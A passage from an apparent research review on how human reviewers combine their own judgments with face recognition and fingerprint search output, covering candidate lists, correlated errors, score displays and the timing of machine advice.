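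Fusion also needs more than a yes or no from each side. Suppose the machine is right 92.5 per cent of the time, or odds of about 12 to 1, and the reviewer 76 per cent, or about 3 to 1. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the machine is about four times as likely to be right as the reviewer. A formula that used only their verdicts would choose the machine's answer every time, and the reviewer would contribute nothing. But if she can also say when she is certain, and her certain answers are right 96 per cent of the time, the odds on those answers are 24 to 1, and the formula should choose them over the machine's.

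A reviewer's certainty is a useful guide only if it tracks her accuracy. In Merino and colleagues' mugshot test, certainty hardly fell as the images got worse, but accuracy dropped sharply. An agency would have to measure how often "certain" answers are right on images as poor as the ones it reviews, because using a figure from clear photographs would give the reviewer's judgment too much weight.

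The reviewer must also record her answer before she sees the machine's. Otherwise the formula counts the machine's answer twice, once directly and once through its influence on her.

### When both rely on the same poor image

A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the machine even without seeing its answer. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair of faces with the similarity score a real algorithm gave that pair. When both images showed the same person, pairs with lower similarity scores also tended to be harder for people (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect). When the images showed different people, higher similarity scores went with lower human accuracy, but the link was weaker (−0.27). The images in that study were fairly clear. In a blurred image, a shadow across the jaw may lead both the reviewer and the algorithm to match a stranger to the candidate.

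How strongly agreement between the reviewer and the machine supports a match depends on whether their errors are related. In an invented example, half of all pairs match, and the machine labels matching pairs "same" ten times as often as non-matching ones. The reviewer, working alone, accepts 80 per cent of matching pairs and 20 per cent of non-matching ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If their errors are unrelated, the odds of a match when both answers are "same" are 10 × 4, or 40 to 1, so the chance of a false match is about 2.4 per cent.

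Suppose that the pairs of different people that fool the machine tend to fool the reviewer too. Among pairs that the machine has already called "same", she accepts 85 per cent of the true matches and 60 per cent of the false ones. Her acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which brings the odds of a true match to 14 to 1 and the chance of a false match to about 6.6 per cent. An investigator who treats the two answers as independent counts part of the same resemblance twice and underestimates the risk of a false match by nearly two-thirds.

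Judging separately does not solve this problem, because the shared error comes from the picture. A second camera's view of the same person could help, since the shadow would probably fall elsewhere. The candidate's height would help for the same reason, if someone can measure it from the recording.

### When a classifier weakens or strengthens a first impression

A classifier is most likely to correct a reviewer when it makes different mistakes from hers and gives her something to check. The trainees in Munich found more aneurysms because the marks drew their attention to places they had missed. A verdict of "different people" doesn't show a face reviewer where to look. If she is already convinced by the resemblance, she has to choose between her own judgment and an answer she cannot examine. The face-matching experiments suggest that she will often choose wrongly, both by rejecting the classifier's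 answer when it is right and by accepting it when it is wrong.

A machine's agreement is more likely to strengthen a mistaken impression when the machine's input depends on that impression. Suppose an investigator thinks he recognises a man in a dark recording. He tries eight frames, and the machine returns "different people" for the first seven and "same person" for the last. If he sends a reviewer only the last frame, he has chosen the evidence based on his suspicion, and the machine's agreement looks much stronger than it was. The reviewer could discount it properly only if the request listed all eight frames and the machine's answer to each.

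## Reviewing a ranked list of candidates

When a machine searches a database, the reviewer compares one probe image with several faces, usually listed with the most similar first. The order suggests an answer before she has looked at anyone's features, although the right person may not be on the list.

### How a search fills the list

An operator can generally set how many candidates the system returns and the minimum score a candidate needs, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025).

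*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a scientist at the American standards institute NIST, shows how the score threshold changes what a reviewer receives, using eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. In an "investigation" search the threshold is zero, so the reviewer receives all eight. With a threshold of 3.0 she receives only the first, and she would have received an empty list if nobody had scored that high.

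A score threshold should return an empty list when the wanted person is not in the database, but it can also remove the right person, because a poor image lowers his score. In a 2019 evaluation, NIST found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. To keep those leads, an agency has to lower the threshold, which also lets strangers through. A tiny image can also produce a misleadingly high score. In one of Grother's examples, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a picture of someone else.

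With good photographs, the ranking is very reliable. According to the US National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a database of 12 million people. Figures like this are for searches where the person is in the database. Grother lists this as a condition for a successful search, along with a recent algorithm, a fairly recent stored photograph and a probe image without serious quality problems.

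### When the wanted person is not in the database

Some photograph always has the highest score, even when the person sought is not in the database. Unless a threshold removes it, that photograph goes to the top of the list, so the reviewer cannot tell from the order of the candidates whether the person is in the database.

Suppose the wanted person is in the database in half of all searches, and ranks first in 90 per cent of those. The reviewer looks only at the first candidate in each search. She accepts 70 per cent of the correct candidates and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

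In 100 searches, the right person ranks first 45 times. A stranger ranks first in the other 55, because the right person is absent in 50 and outranked in 5. The reviewer accepts 31.5 right candidates and 16.5 wrong ones, so about a third of the candidates she accepts (16.5 out of 48) are wrong.

A better algorithm would hardly change this. If it put the right person first every time he was in the database, 30 per cent of her acceptances would still be wrong, because 15 of the 16.5 errors come from searches in which he was absent. The share of wanted people who are in the database has a much larger effect:

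| Wanted people in the database | Right candidates accepted per 100 searches | Wrong candidates accepted per 100 searches | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.4 | 8.4 | 14% |
| 50% | 31.5 | 16.5 | 34% |
| 20% | 12.6 | 24.6 | 66% |

An agency seldom knows which row applies to it, because a search that produces no identification may mean that the person was absent or that the reviewer missed him.

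The acceptance rates in the example are somewhat pessimistic. Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers on the errors of commercial algorithms. The volunteers accepted 67 per cent of same-person pairs and, across all the algorithms, between 8.5 and 21 per cent of different-person pairs, depending on the pairs' scores. If the example used 67 and 21 per cent instead of 70 and 30, about 28 per cent of acceptances would be wrong. But those volunteers judged single pairs and had no ranking to influence them.

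Software may be able to detect that the person is absent from the gallery before a reviewer sees the list. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, ran each probe image through several independently trained algorithms and treated the person as present only if all of them ranked the same candidate first. They compared this rule with the best possible score threshold, which no agency could set in practice. On severely degraded images, when the rule declared someone present, the first candidate was the right person 97 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 84 per cent for the threshold. The rule is better at recognising absent people than present ones, so it misses some real leads.

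Another method, from *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), uses the other stored photographs of the top-ranked candidate. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should tend to rank high too, whereas a stranger may resemble the probe image in only one photograph. The method works only with newer algorithms. The search that led to Robert Williams returned only one of his two licence photographs. He was not ranked first, so the method would not have applied directly, but an analyst could have treated the missing photograph as a reason for doubt.

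### Larger databases and closer look-alikes

A larger database contains more strangers who happen to look like the suspect, and the search puts the closest of them at the top of the list. A reviewer may therefore see a resemblance that would be remarkable between two people picked at random but is ordinary for the best match out of millions.

More accurate algorithms may make candidate lists harder to review. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer face matchers. Because the wrong candidates on the newer lists looked more like the right person, examiners picked him less often when he was there and rejected the whole list less often when he was not. An agency may still gain from a newer algorithm if it puts the right person on the list more often,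 but its reviewers may catch fewer wrong candidates than before.

### Eight faces from a million passports

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those that Australian passport officers check for fraud. When someone applies for a passport, software searches the existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. The researchers used real application photographs to search a database of more than a million images and took the eight most similar faces from each search. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the eight faces so participants could not follow the software's ranking.

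In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, with no time limit. They answered correctly for 45 per cent of adult applicants, 41 per cent of adolescents and 39 per cent of children. Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent but caught no frauds.

The second experiment compared 24 review staff, 7 facial examiners, and 48 students and members of the public. The review staff checked candidate lists as one part of processing passport applications, and the examiners were specialists who investigated suspected fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The review staff were right on 48.1 per cent of lists, the students and members of the public on 47.6 per cent, and the examiners on 69.1 per cent. The time limit probably does not explain the low scores, since the students in the first experiment had done no better without one.

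The examiners did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Among ordinary participants, most errors seem to have been choosing a wrong face. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person made an error on half of the lists and chose the wrong person 40 per cent of the time.

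White and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on ageing, because the two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists where the applicant was absent. For those, they suggest that software searching a huge database finds more convincing strangers than people did when assembling line-ups for earlier experiments. Consistent with this, participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52 per cent against 48), although people usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match. The researchers suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more people among whom to find close look-alikes for white applicants.

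The experiment used controlled passport photographs, and a reviewer with a blurred street image would probably do worse. The right person also appeared more often in the experiment than in real passport checks. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer may check hundreds of lists without a true match. When matches are that rare, officers probably become less willing to declare one, which would reduce wrong choices but let more fraud through.

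### How many candidates to show

An agency can ask for a longer list to reduce the chance that it leaves out the right person. In one of Grother's demonstrations, ten algorithms searched 12 million people for his own 2004 portrait, using difficult photographs of him. For one photograph, a single algorithm found the portrait at rank 15, so a reviewer with a list of ten would not have seen it. For another, the portrait was not among the first 50.

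Longer lists make the review worse. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of the list for inexperienced and experienced reviewers. In one experiment, Australian government employees who worked as face examiners saw lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With 100 faces, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers chose the right person less often, accepted more wrong people, took longer and felt less confident.

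Correct answers tended to come quickly. Heyer and colleagues interpret the slower ones as guesses people made after searching the list without success. If they are right, a reviewer who has gone through 100 faces without recognising anyone should be wary of a candidate who starts to look plausible on the second pass.

A longer list can therefore be more likely to contain the right person but less likely to lead the reviewer to him. In an invented example, a list of 10 contains him 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer picks him out in 70 per cent of those cases, so she finds him in 56 per cent of searches. A list of 100 contains him 90 per cent of the time, but she picks him out in only 55 per cent of those cases. She therefore finds him in about 50 per cent of searches, and has 90 more strangers to choose from. An agency would have to measure both rates on its own images to choose a good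 length. The lists of 243 candidates in the Williams case were far longer than any that Heyer and colleagues tested.

### Moving a fingerprint up and down the list

Fingerprint databases also return ranked lists. Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects the examiner. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* was their report to the US Justice Department, and it led to a journal article in 2012. They gave 23 working examiners 160 crime-scene marks each, all of medium or low quality, with a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each mark. The examiners believed this was ordinary casework. They had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

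About half the lists contained the matching print. The researchers put it at the top for some examiners and near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom for others, so any difference in how examiners treated the same pair of prints could come from the matching print's position in the list.

Overall, the match's position in the list had no clear effect on whether examiners missed it. They failed to identify it 26 per cent of the time when it was at the top, 28 per cent near the top, 31 per cent near the bottom and 26 per cent at the very bottom, and these differences could be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on the match when it was at the top, and when they compared quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was further down. The researchers did not control how long anyone took, so they cannot say whether haste caused the misses.

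The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests they pressed the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the list.

False identifications may result from similarity rather than list position, because the machine ranks the most similar prints highest and these are easier to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists where the real match was lower down, and that similarity alone would have produced errors only on lists without a match. Their reply is not conclusive, because an examiner can fail to recognise a smudged true match and also be fooled by a close look-alike above it.

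A second experiment gives their explanation more support. The researchers shuffled some of the lists, so the prints at the top were no longer the most similar. False identifications were again more common near the top, and for lists of 10 they were more common on the shuffled lists. But the experiment produced only 31 false identifications, and the report does not separately give their positions on the shuffled lists.

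The researchers also spread the similarity scores further apart, which had no clear overall effect on how many matches examiners missed. They concluded that examiners responded more to rank than to score.

### Scores and criminal records beside three candidates

Stewart and Kukucka ran the closest equivalent study with faces. They recruited 149 American adults online and showed each of them two simulated searches. The probe images came from security cameras in real criminal investigations. The three candidates in each search were similar-looking people whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

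In one search, the candidates had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they had randomly assigned biographies: one had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the person in the probe image and then said which, if any, was the culprit. In the search with scores, 110 participants chose a candidate, and 84 did in the search with biographies.

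| Information beside the candidate | Average likeness (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed the likeness ratings, but participants chose the three candidates about equally often. With the biographies, participants chose the man with the criminal record in 43 of the 84 identifications, far more than an equal share, but the overall difference in likeness ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

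Order may partly explain the effect of the scores on the ratings. The candidate scored 98 always came first, the one scored 90 second and the one scored 84 third, and people may rate the first face they see more generously. The biographies do not have this problem, because the researchers varied which candidate received which biography.

It is also unclear why participants so often chose the man with a criminal record. They had to say who matched the probe image and therefore committed the crime. Some may have thought that a man with robbery convictions was more likely to be the robber, without thinking that his face looked more like the one in the image. A police reviewer who did this would still put an innocent man under suspicion because of his past.

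The man who had been in prison received about a quarter of the identifications, although he could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. Participants were generally not very attentive. Only 21 made fewer than two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

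The experiment cannot show whether biographies influence people more than scores do. The faces in the search with scores were all white, those in the search with biographies were all Black, and 69 per cent of the participants were white. People tend to find faces of another race harder to compare, and bias can have more influence on harder comparisons, so race could explain the difference.

The experiment also had no comparison group without scores, so it does not show whether three high scores made participants more willing to choose anyone. About three-quarters of them identified somebody in the search with scores.

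The participants had no professional training and did only two searches, too few to learn how reliable the system was. In published comments on Stewart and Kukucka, a referee points out that forensic examiners work slowly, feature by feature, and make fewer confident errors. Stewart and Kukucka reply that many real users of face searches have no formal training either. They argue that their results may understate the problem because their candidates did not closely resemble the people in the probe images, while real lists are longer and contain closer look-alikes. Both sides have a point, and only an experiment with working reviewers and realistic lists could show which matters more. The experiment would also need lists that contain the right person, because a misleading score or record could make reviewers miss that person.

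### Safeguards for candidate lists

Stewart and Kukucka propose several changes to the way reviewers see these lists. Most of the support for them comes from outside face searches.

| Safeguard | Closest evidence from faces | Other sources of support |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the scores | Random scores changed likeness ratings but not choices | Proposals for fingerprint searches |
| Shuffle the candidates | White and colleagues used random order, but did not compare it with ranked order | Fingerprint errors near the top of lists |
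| Show one candidate at a time | No direct comparison in the experiments above | Eyewitness research |
| Warn that the person may be absent | No direct comparison in the experiments above | Eyewitness research |
| Add known-innocent faces | An experiment with a single suspect | Eyewitness line-ups and other forensic comparisons |

The experiment with biographies most directly supports removing criminal records, as Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded would also require.

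Hiding the scores is more of a precaution, since nobody has shown that scores change whom people choose from a list. A weak score can also be a useful sign that the person is absent. An agency can use the scores without showing them to the reviewer if the software applies a threshold or a consensus rule before releasing the list.

Shuffling the list gives the advantage of being examined first and longest to a random candidate instead of the machine's top-ranked one. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more true matches on shuffled lists, which seems to count against shuffling. However, the examiners did not know about the shuffling, and the scores stayed in order while the prints moved, so a true match could end up beside a low score. An agency could avoid misleading reviewers in this way by telling them about the shuffling and hiding the scores. In the third experiment,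 shuffling had no clear effect on misses, and Dror and Wertheim thought it premature to recommend it.

Shuffling the list also takes more of the reviewer's time if she would otherwise stop at the first convincing match. If the machine usually ranks the right person first, she will usually find him immediately on a ranked list, but she has to look at an average of 5.5 faces to find him on a shuffled list of 10, and 50.5 on a shuffled list of 100. Shuffling therefore suits short lists that she has to examine in full anyway. It won't make the comparisons easy. The people White and colleagues tested made many errors on lists in random order.

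One face in a list will always look most like the probe image, and viewing candidates one at a time should discourage a reviewer from choosing it for that reason alone. The reviewer would record an answer for each candidate before seeing the next. This idea comes from eyewitness research, and the benefit may not carry over, because a witness relies on memory while a reviewer can keep looking at the probe image. The fingerprint examiners also had to reach a separate conclusion on every candidate, yet their false identifications were still concentrated near the top of the list.

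A warning that the person may be absent is easy to add, but it may only make reviewers more reluctant to accept anyone. Suppose that in the earlier example, with half of the wanted people in the database, a warning lowers acceptance of right candidates from 70 to 60 per cent and of wrong ones from 30 to 20 per cent. In 100 searches, the reviewer then accepts 11 wrong people instead of 16.5, but also 27 right ones instead of 31.5. About 29 per cent of her acceptances are still wrong. An agency that fears wrongful arrests more than missed leads would be better off with the warning, but the reviewer would be no better at telling faces apart.

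In an eyewitness line-up, most of the people are fillers known to be innocent, so the police know that a witness who picks one has made a mistake. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who died before the crime. If a list contained five candidates from the search and five equally similar dead people, a reviewer choosing among strangers would pick a dead person about half the time, and those choices would put nobody under suspicion. Ten such choices in 100 reviews would suggest that the reviewer had also wrongly chosen a living person about ten times.

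Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, had participants compare video evidence with a suspect's photograph shown among photographs of five people who were not suspects. This is a useful model for cases in which the police already have a suspect, but it does not reproduce a search, where software has picked every candidate because they resemble the person in the image.

In a search, the added faces would have to resemble the probe image as closely as the real candidates do. A collection of photographs of dead people will usually be much smaller than the database the police search, so its closest look-alikes will be less convincing and reviewers will pick them less often. The agency would then underestimate how often its reviewers choose the wrong living person.

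## When and how to show the machine's answer

An agency can choose whether to hide the scores on a candidate list. For a single pair of faces, it also has to decide when to show the machine's answer, whether to show it as a verdict or a score, and what to put beside it. A change that protects reviewers from the machine's mistakes can also reduce the help they get from it, so each option needs testing on cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong.

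### Advice on request

A reviewer who doesn't see the machine's verdict at first cannot anchor on it and has to look at the faces herself. She can then ask for the verdict when she needs it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on delayed advice with paid online participants living in Germany. They judged pairs of clear, front-facing photographs of men, and half of the pairs showed the same man twice. A real face recognition system was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and the best tenth of them earned a bonus.

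In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the verdict appeared beside the faces. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did about 27 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the two arrangements. The next table gives approximate accuracy for an average participant and an average pair, calculated from the published regression.

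| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown at once | 96% | 69% |
| Verdict requested | 97% | 62% |
| Verdict not requested | 94% | 81% |

Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also show how often people gave the same answer as the machine. When the machine was wrong, people agreed with it 31 per cent of the time if its verdict appeared at once and 38 per cent if they had asked for it, though that difference could be chance. People probably asked when they were unsure, so they had little reason to reject a wrong verdict. When they did not ask, the machine's mistakes could not mislead them, but they also went without its help on the pairs it got right.

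Participants chose when to ask for the machine's answer, so the last two rows partly reflect which pairs they found easy. Comparing all the pairs in each arrangement avoids this. In the same regression, making people ask lowered accuracy by about 0.6 of a percentage point where the machine was right (more under-reliance) and raised it by about 6.5 points where the machine was wrong (less over-reliance). The loss was only just statistically significant, and the gain was not significant. The machine was right on 92.5% of pairs, so the two effects almost cancel, with 0.56 of a point lost overall (0.925 × 0.6) and 0.49 gained (0.075 × 6.5).

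In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, and the system's similarity score appeared either automatically or on request. They asked for the score on 12 per cent of pairs with a correct verdict and 20 per cent of pairs with a wrong one, so they may have suspected some of the wrong verdicts. After asking, they followed the verdict less often and made more errors on pairs with a correct verdict. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. They describe the scores as "actually detrimental", but people's doubts could have caused both the requests and the errors. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the score appeared automatically or on request.

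### Advice only after disagreement

A reviewer who asks for help only when she feels unsure will miss the mistakes she makes confidently. In the third experiment, the software therefore controlled when to show the verdict. Participants answered first. If the verdict contradicted their answer, they saw it and could change their answer. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs this way, 40 with the verdict shown immediately, and 40 with no advice.

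Reviewers did better with either kind of advice than with none. They were right on 93.2 per cent of pairs when the machine's verdict appeared only after disagreement and, based on the published error rates, on 92.3 per cent when it appeared at once. This difference could be due to chance. The table below converts the rates into errors per 1,000 pairs. The machine would get 75 of every 1,000 pairs wrong.

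| Type of error | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the machine's mistake without seeing its verdict | | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 21 to 9 and under-reliance from 56 to 40. But the 9 excludes the 19 pairs on which participants had made the machine's mistake by themselves. With those included, participants' final answers repeated 28 of the machine's 75 mistakes, compared with 21 when they saw the verdict at once. The researchers' analysis also found participants significantly less accurate under the disagreement rule on the pairs the machine got wrong. Their conclusion that later advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance therefore fits the first experiment better than this one.

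People showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They kept their answer 84 per cent of the time when they had been right and the machine wrong, and switched 59 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and the machine right. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made an error, but correctly giving up a wrong answer left them no more confident than making an error did. An agency therefore could not use low confidence after a disagreement to tell whether the reviewer had corrected a mistake or made one.

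The disagreement rule would probably help less with poor images. These photographs were clear, and participants' first answers were right about 88 per cent of the time. On a blurred image, a reviewer working alone will make more mistakes, and more of them may match the machine's. The rule would give no warning in those cases, so false matches like those that fooled some of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers would go through. Showing the machine's answer after every first answer would not catch them either, because the two would already match.

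### Making reviewers decide first

Two earlier studies also compared immediate advice with advice that came after people had begun to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient.

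| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Decide first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Delaying the AI's suggestions reduced the harm from wrong ones, but people still did much worse on those meals than they would have without the AI. Their overall score hardly changed, so their accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent on these figures. The researchers found no clear differences among the three ways of delaying advice and reported them together, so the result does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants also rated the delayed systems as more complex.

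Professionals reacted similarly to late advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's answers at once, and others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who decided first rarely changed their diagnosis and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer may make a person more committed to it.

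Radiologists who followed the AI more gained only marginally, even though it was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its errors. The timing of the AI's answer made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder for those. Deciding before seeing the answer did not take longer, although the researchers had expected reopening a finished diagnosis to take extra effort.

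The right answers in this study were uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it, and they deliberately chose many images on which that panel had disagreed. Some of the AI's "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism matters more than speed. The disagreement experiment gives that suggestion little support, since people ended up repeating more of the machine's mistakes. The reviewer's first answer is still worth recording, because an agency needs it to combine the reviewer's judgement with the machine's.

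### A verdict or a similarity score

A verdict alone doesn't show how close the machine came to giving the opposite answer. If a system labels every pair of images scoring above 60 "same", the reviewer sees that word for both a 61 and a 95. If she also saw the scores, she could trust the 95 more and rely on her own comparison for the 61.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested this with Londoners in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. They used the unaltered output of a real system on 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and rated it again with the system's output. Of these participants, 54 saw the output as a score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the cut-off, and 56 saw it as a verdict. Everyone knew that about a tenth of the pairs were mismatches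 and that the system had been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time in similar tests.

Nobody did as well as the system, which made no mistakes on these pairs, because people overruled some of its answers. The two kinds of output improved sensitivity by almost the same amount, but people who saw verdicts were more willing to say "same" (a lower criterion) and made more errors on pairs of different people.

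People who saw verdicts had a lower criterion than people who saw scores, meaning they leaned more towards "same", even in the first ratings, which they gave before seeing the system's output for that pair. The criterion dropped early in the session for the verdict group and more gradually for the score group. A first answer is therefore not entirely free of the machine's influence, since a reviewer who has seen "match" a hundred times may expect it again. However, a separate group of 111 Londoners, who never saw any output, leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict group did in its first ratings, so the scores may have made people more cautious, rather than the verdicts making them less cautious.

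Mueller and colleagues also measured how far the system's output moved each rating, as a share of the largest possible move in that direction. For example, a change from 4 to 5 on the six-point scale was half of the possible move. People who saw scores appropriately changed their ratings more when the score was further from the cut-off (a correlation of 0.68 on matching pairs). People who saw verdicts changed their ratings by about the same share on every pair, so they became too confident on the pairs where the system's verdict was least certain.

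The experiment could not show whether scores help people reject wrong advice, because the system was never wrong. In their other 2026 paper, Kokje and colleagues tested this with a system that was wrong on 12 of 160 pairs. Their 75 participants saw only a verdict for half of the pairs, and a verdict with a similarity percentage for the other half. The percentage raised overall accuracy by 1.1 points and made people more certain, but the improvement came entirely from pairs the machine got right. When the machine was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though this could be chance.

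This is surprising because most of the machine's wrong verdicts had percentage scores close to its cut-off, so a careful reader could have doubted those verdicts. There are several possible reasons why people did not.

When a verdict appears beside the score, people already know which side of the cut-off the pair falls on. They may then read the score as extra support for the verdict, which would explain why they became more certain. Mueller and colleagues' participants could work out the verdict only by comparing the score with the cut-off, and in doing so they saw how narrow the margin was.

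The score also doesn't show whether the jaw or the eyes produced the resemblance, so the reviewer has nothing new to check in the photographs. And it isn't independent evidence for the verdict, because both come from the same comparison.

Even a reader who understood the warning would need to know how often the machine is wrong near the cut-off. Suppose a machine gets 925 of 1,000 pairs right. A hundred pairs have scores near the cut-off, and the machine is wrong on 40 of these but on only 35 of the other 900. A reviewer who can judge 70 of the 100 close pairs correctly should use her own judgement on all 100 and follow the machine on the rest. Together they would get 70 + 865 = 935 pairs right, ten more than the machine alone. She could decide to do this from a message such as "near the cut-off: wrong on 40 of 100 test pairs", but not from the bare figure "62%".

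The test pairs would have to be as poor as her own images. Even then, a stranger who closely resembles the suspect can score well above the cut-off, and the high score would give false reassurance in the cases that lead to wrongful arrests.

### Telling reviewers how accurate the system is

Agencies could also state the machine's overall accuracy, so that reviewers know how much to rely on it. Barragan and colleagues tried this in a second study with 497 people. They told one group that the algorithm was 65 per cent accurate and another that it was 95 per cent accurate. Both groups judged the masked faces from the first study, with the stated accuracy shown beside each pair. The labels were again random, so they were right half the time.

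| Stated accuracy | Label | Hit rate | False-match rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | "Different people" | 59% | 24% | 0.24 |
| 65% | "Same person" | 66% | 29% | 0.08 |
| 95% | "Different people" | 61% | 21% | 0.27 |
| 95% | "Same person" | 67% | 32% | 0.02 |

The gap between the criteria was 0.16 for the group that heard 65 per cent and 0.25 for the group that heard 95 per cent. Accuracy did not differ between these two groups. The gap was 0.45 in the first study, where people received no figure. The researchers conclude that reminding people about errors makes them follow an algorithm less.

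Comparing the second study with the first gives weaker evidence than a single experiment would. The second study had no group that saw masked faces and labels without a stated accuracy. It also excluded people who could not correctly repeat the accuracy figure, so those who remained may have been more attentive. Only the 65 per cent group had a significantly smaller gap than the first study's masked group, which had just 50 members.

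The size of the gaps also suggests that people did not use the figure as a probability. Under the bell-curve formula, the ideal gap is about 1.3 for a label that is right 65 per cent of the time and about 5.9 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Anyone who believed the 95 per cent figure should therefore have copied nearly every label. The measured gaps were far smaller than the ideal ones, even though most people, when asked afterwards, estimated the algorithm's accuracy at close to the stated figure. Hearing a number may only have reminded people that the algorithm could be wrong.

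Kokje and colleagues tested stated accuracy with useful advice instead of random labels. They gave 94 university participants the verdicts of a system that was right about 93 per cent of the time. They described the same system as 95 per cent accurate for one set of pairs, 70 per cent accurate for another and of unknown accuracy for a third. A fourth set came without advice. On their regression, an average participant would be right on about these shares of average pairs:

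| Information about the system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No advice | 92.2% |
| "70% accurate" | 93.3% |
| "95% accurate" | 94.0% |
| Accuracy unknown | 94.1% |

The gain was largest when people received no accuracy figure, but the differences among the three conditions with advice were not statistically significant, so the result gives no good reason to hide the system's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock similarly found that telling some participants their system's true accuracy made no reliable difference.

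The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they measured different things. Barragan's team measured how far random labels shifted people's answers, and counted a smaller shift as an improvement. The German study measured how many pairs people got right with mostly correct advice, so a smaller shift can mean lower accuracy. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The German participants got most pairs right without help, so they had little need of the machine. In every pair that the Maryland participants judged with labels, a mask hid half of one face. Each German participant also saw all three descriptions, which may have made the figures stand out more than if they had seen only one.

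The Maryland participants still largely accepted the stated rate after judging 12 pairs with labels that were right only half the time. A reviewer might likewise keep trusting a supplier's figure that comes from much clearer images than hers.

### Heat maps and confidence displays

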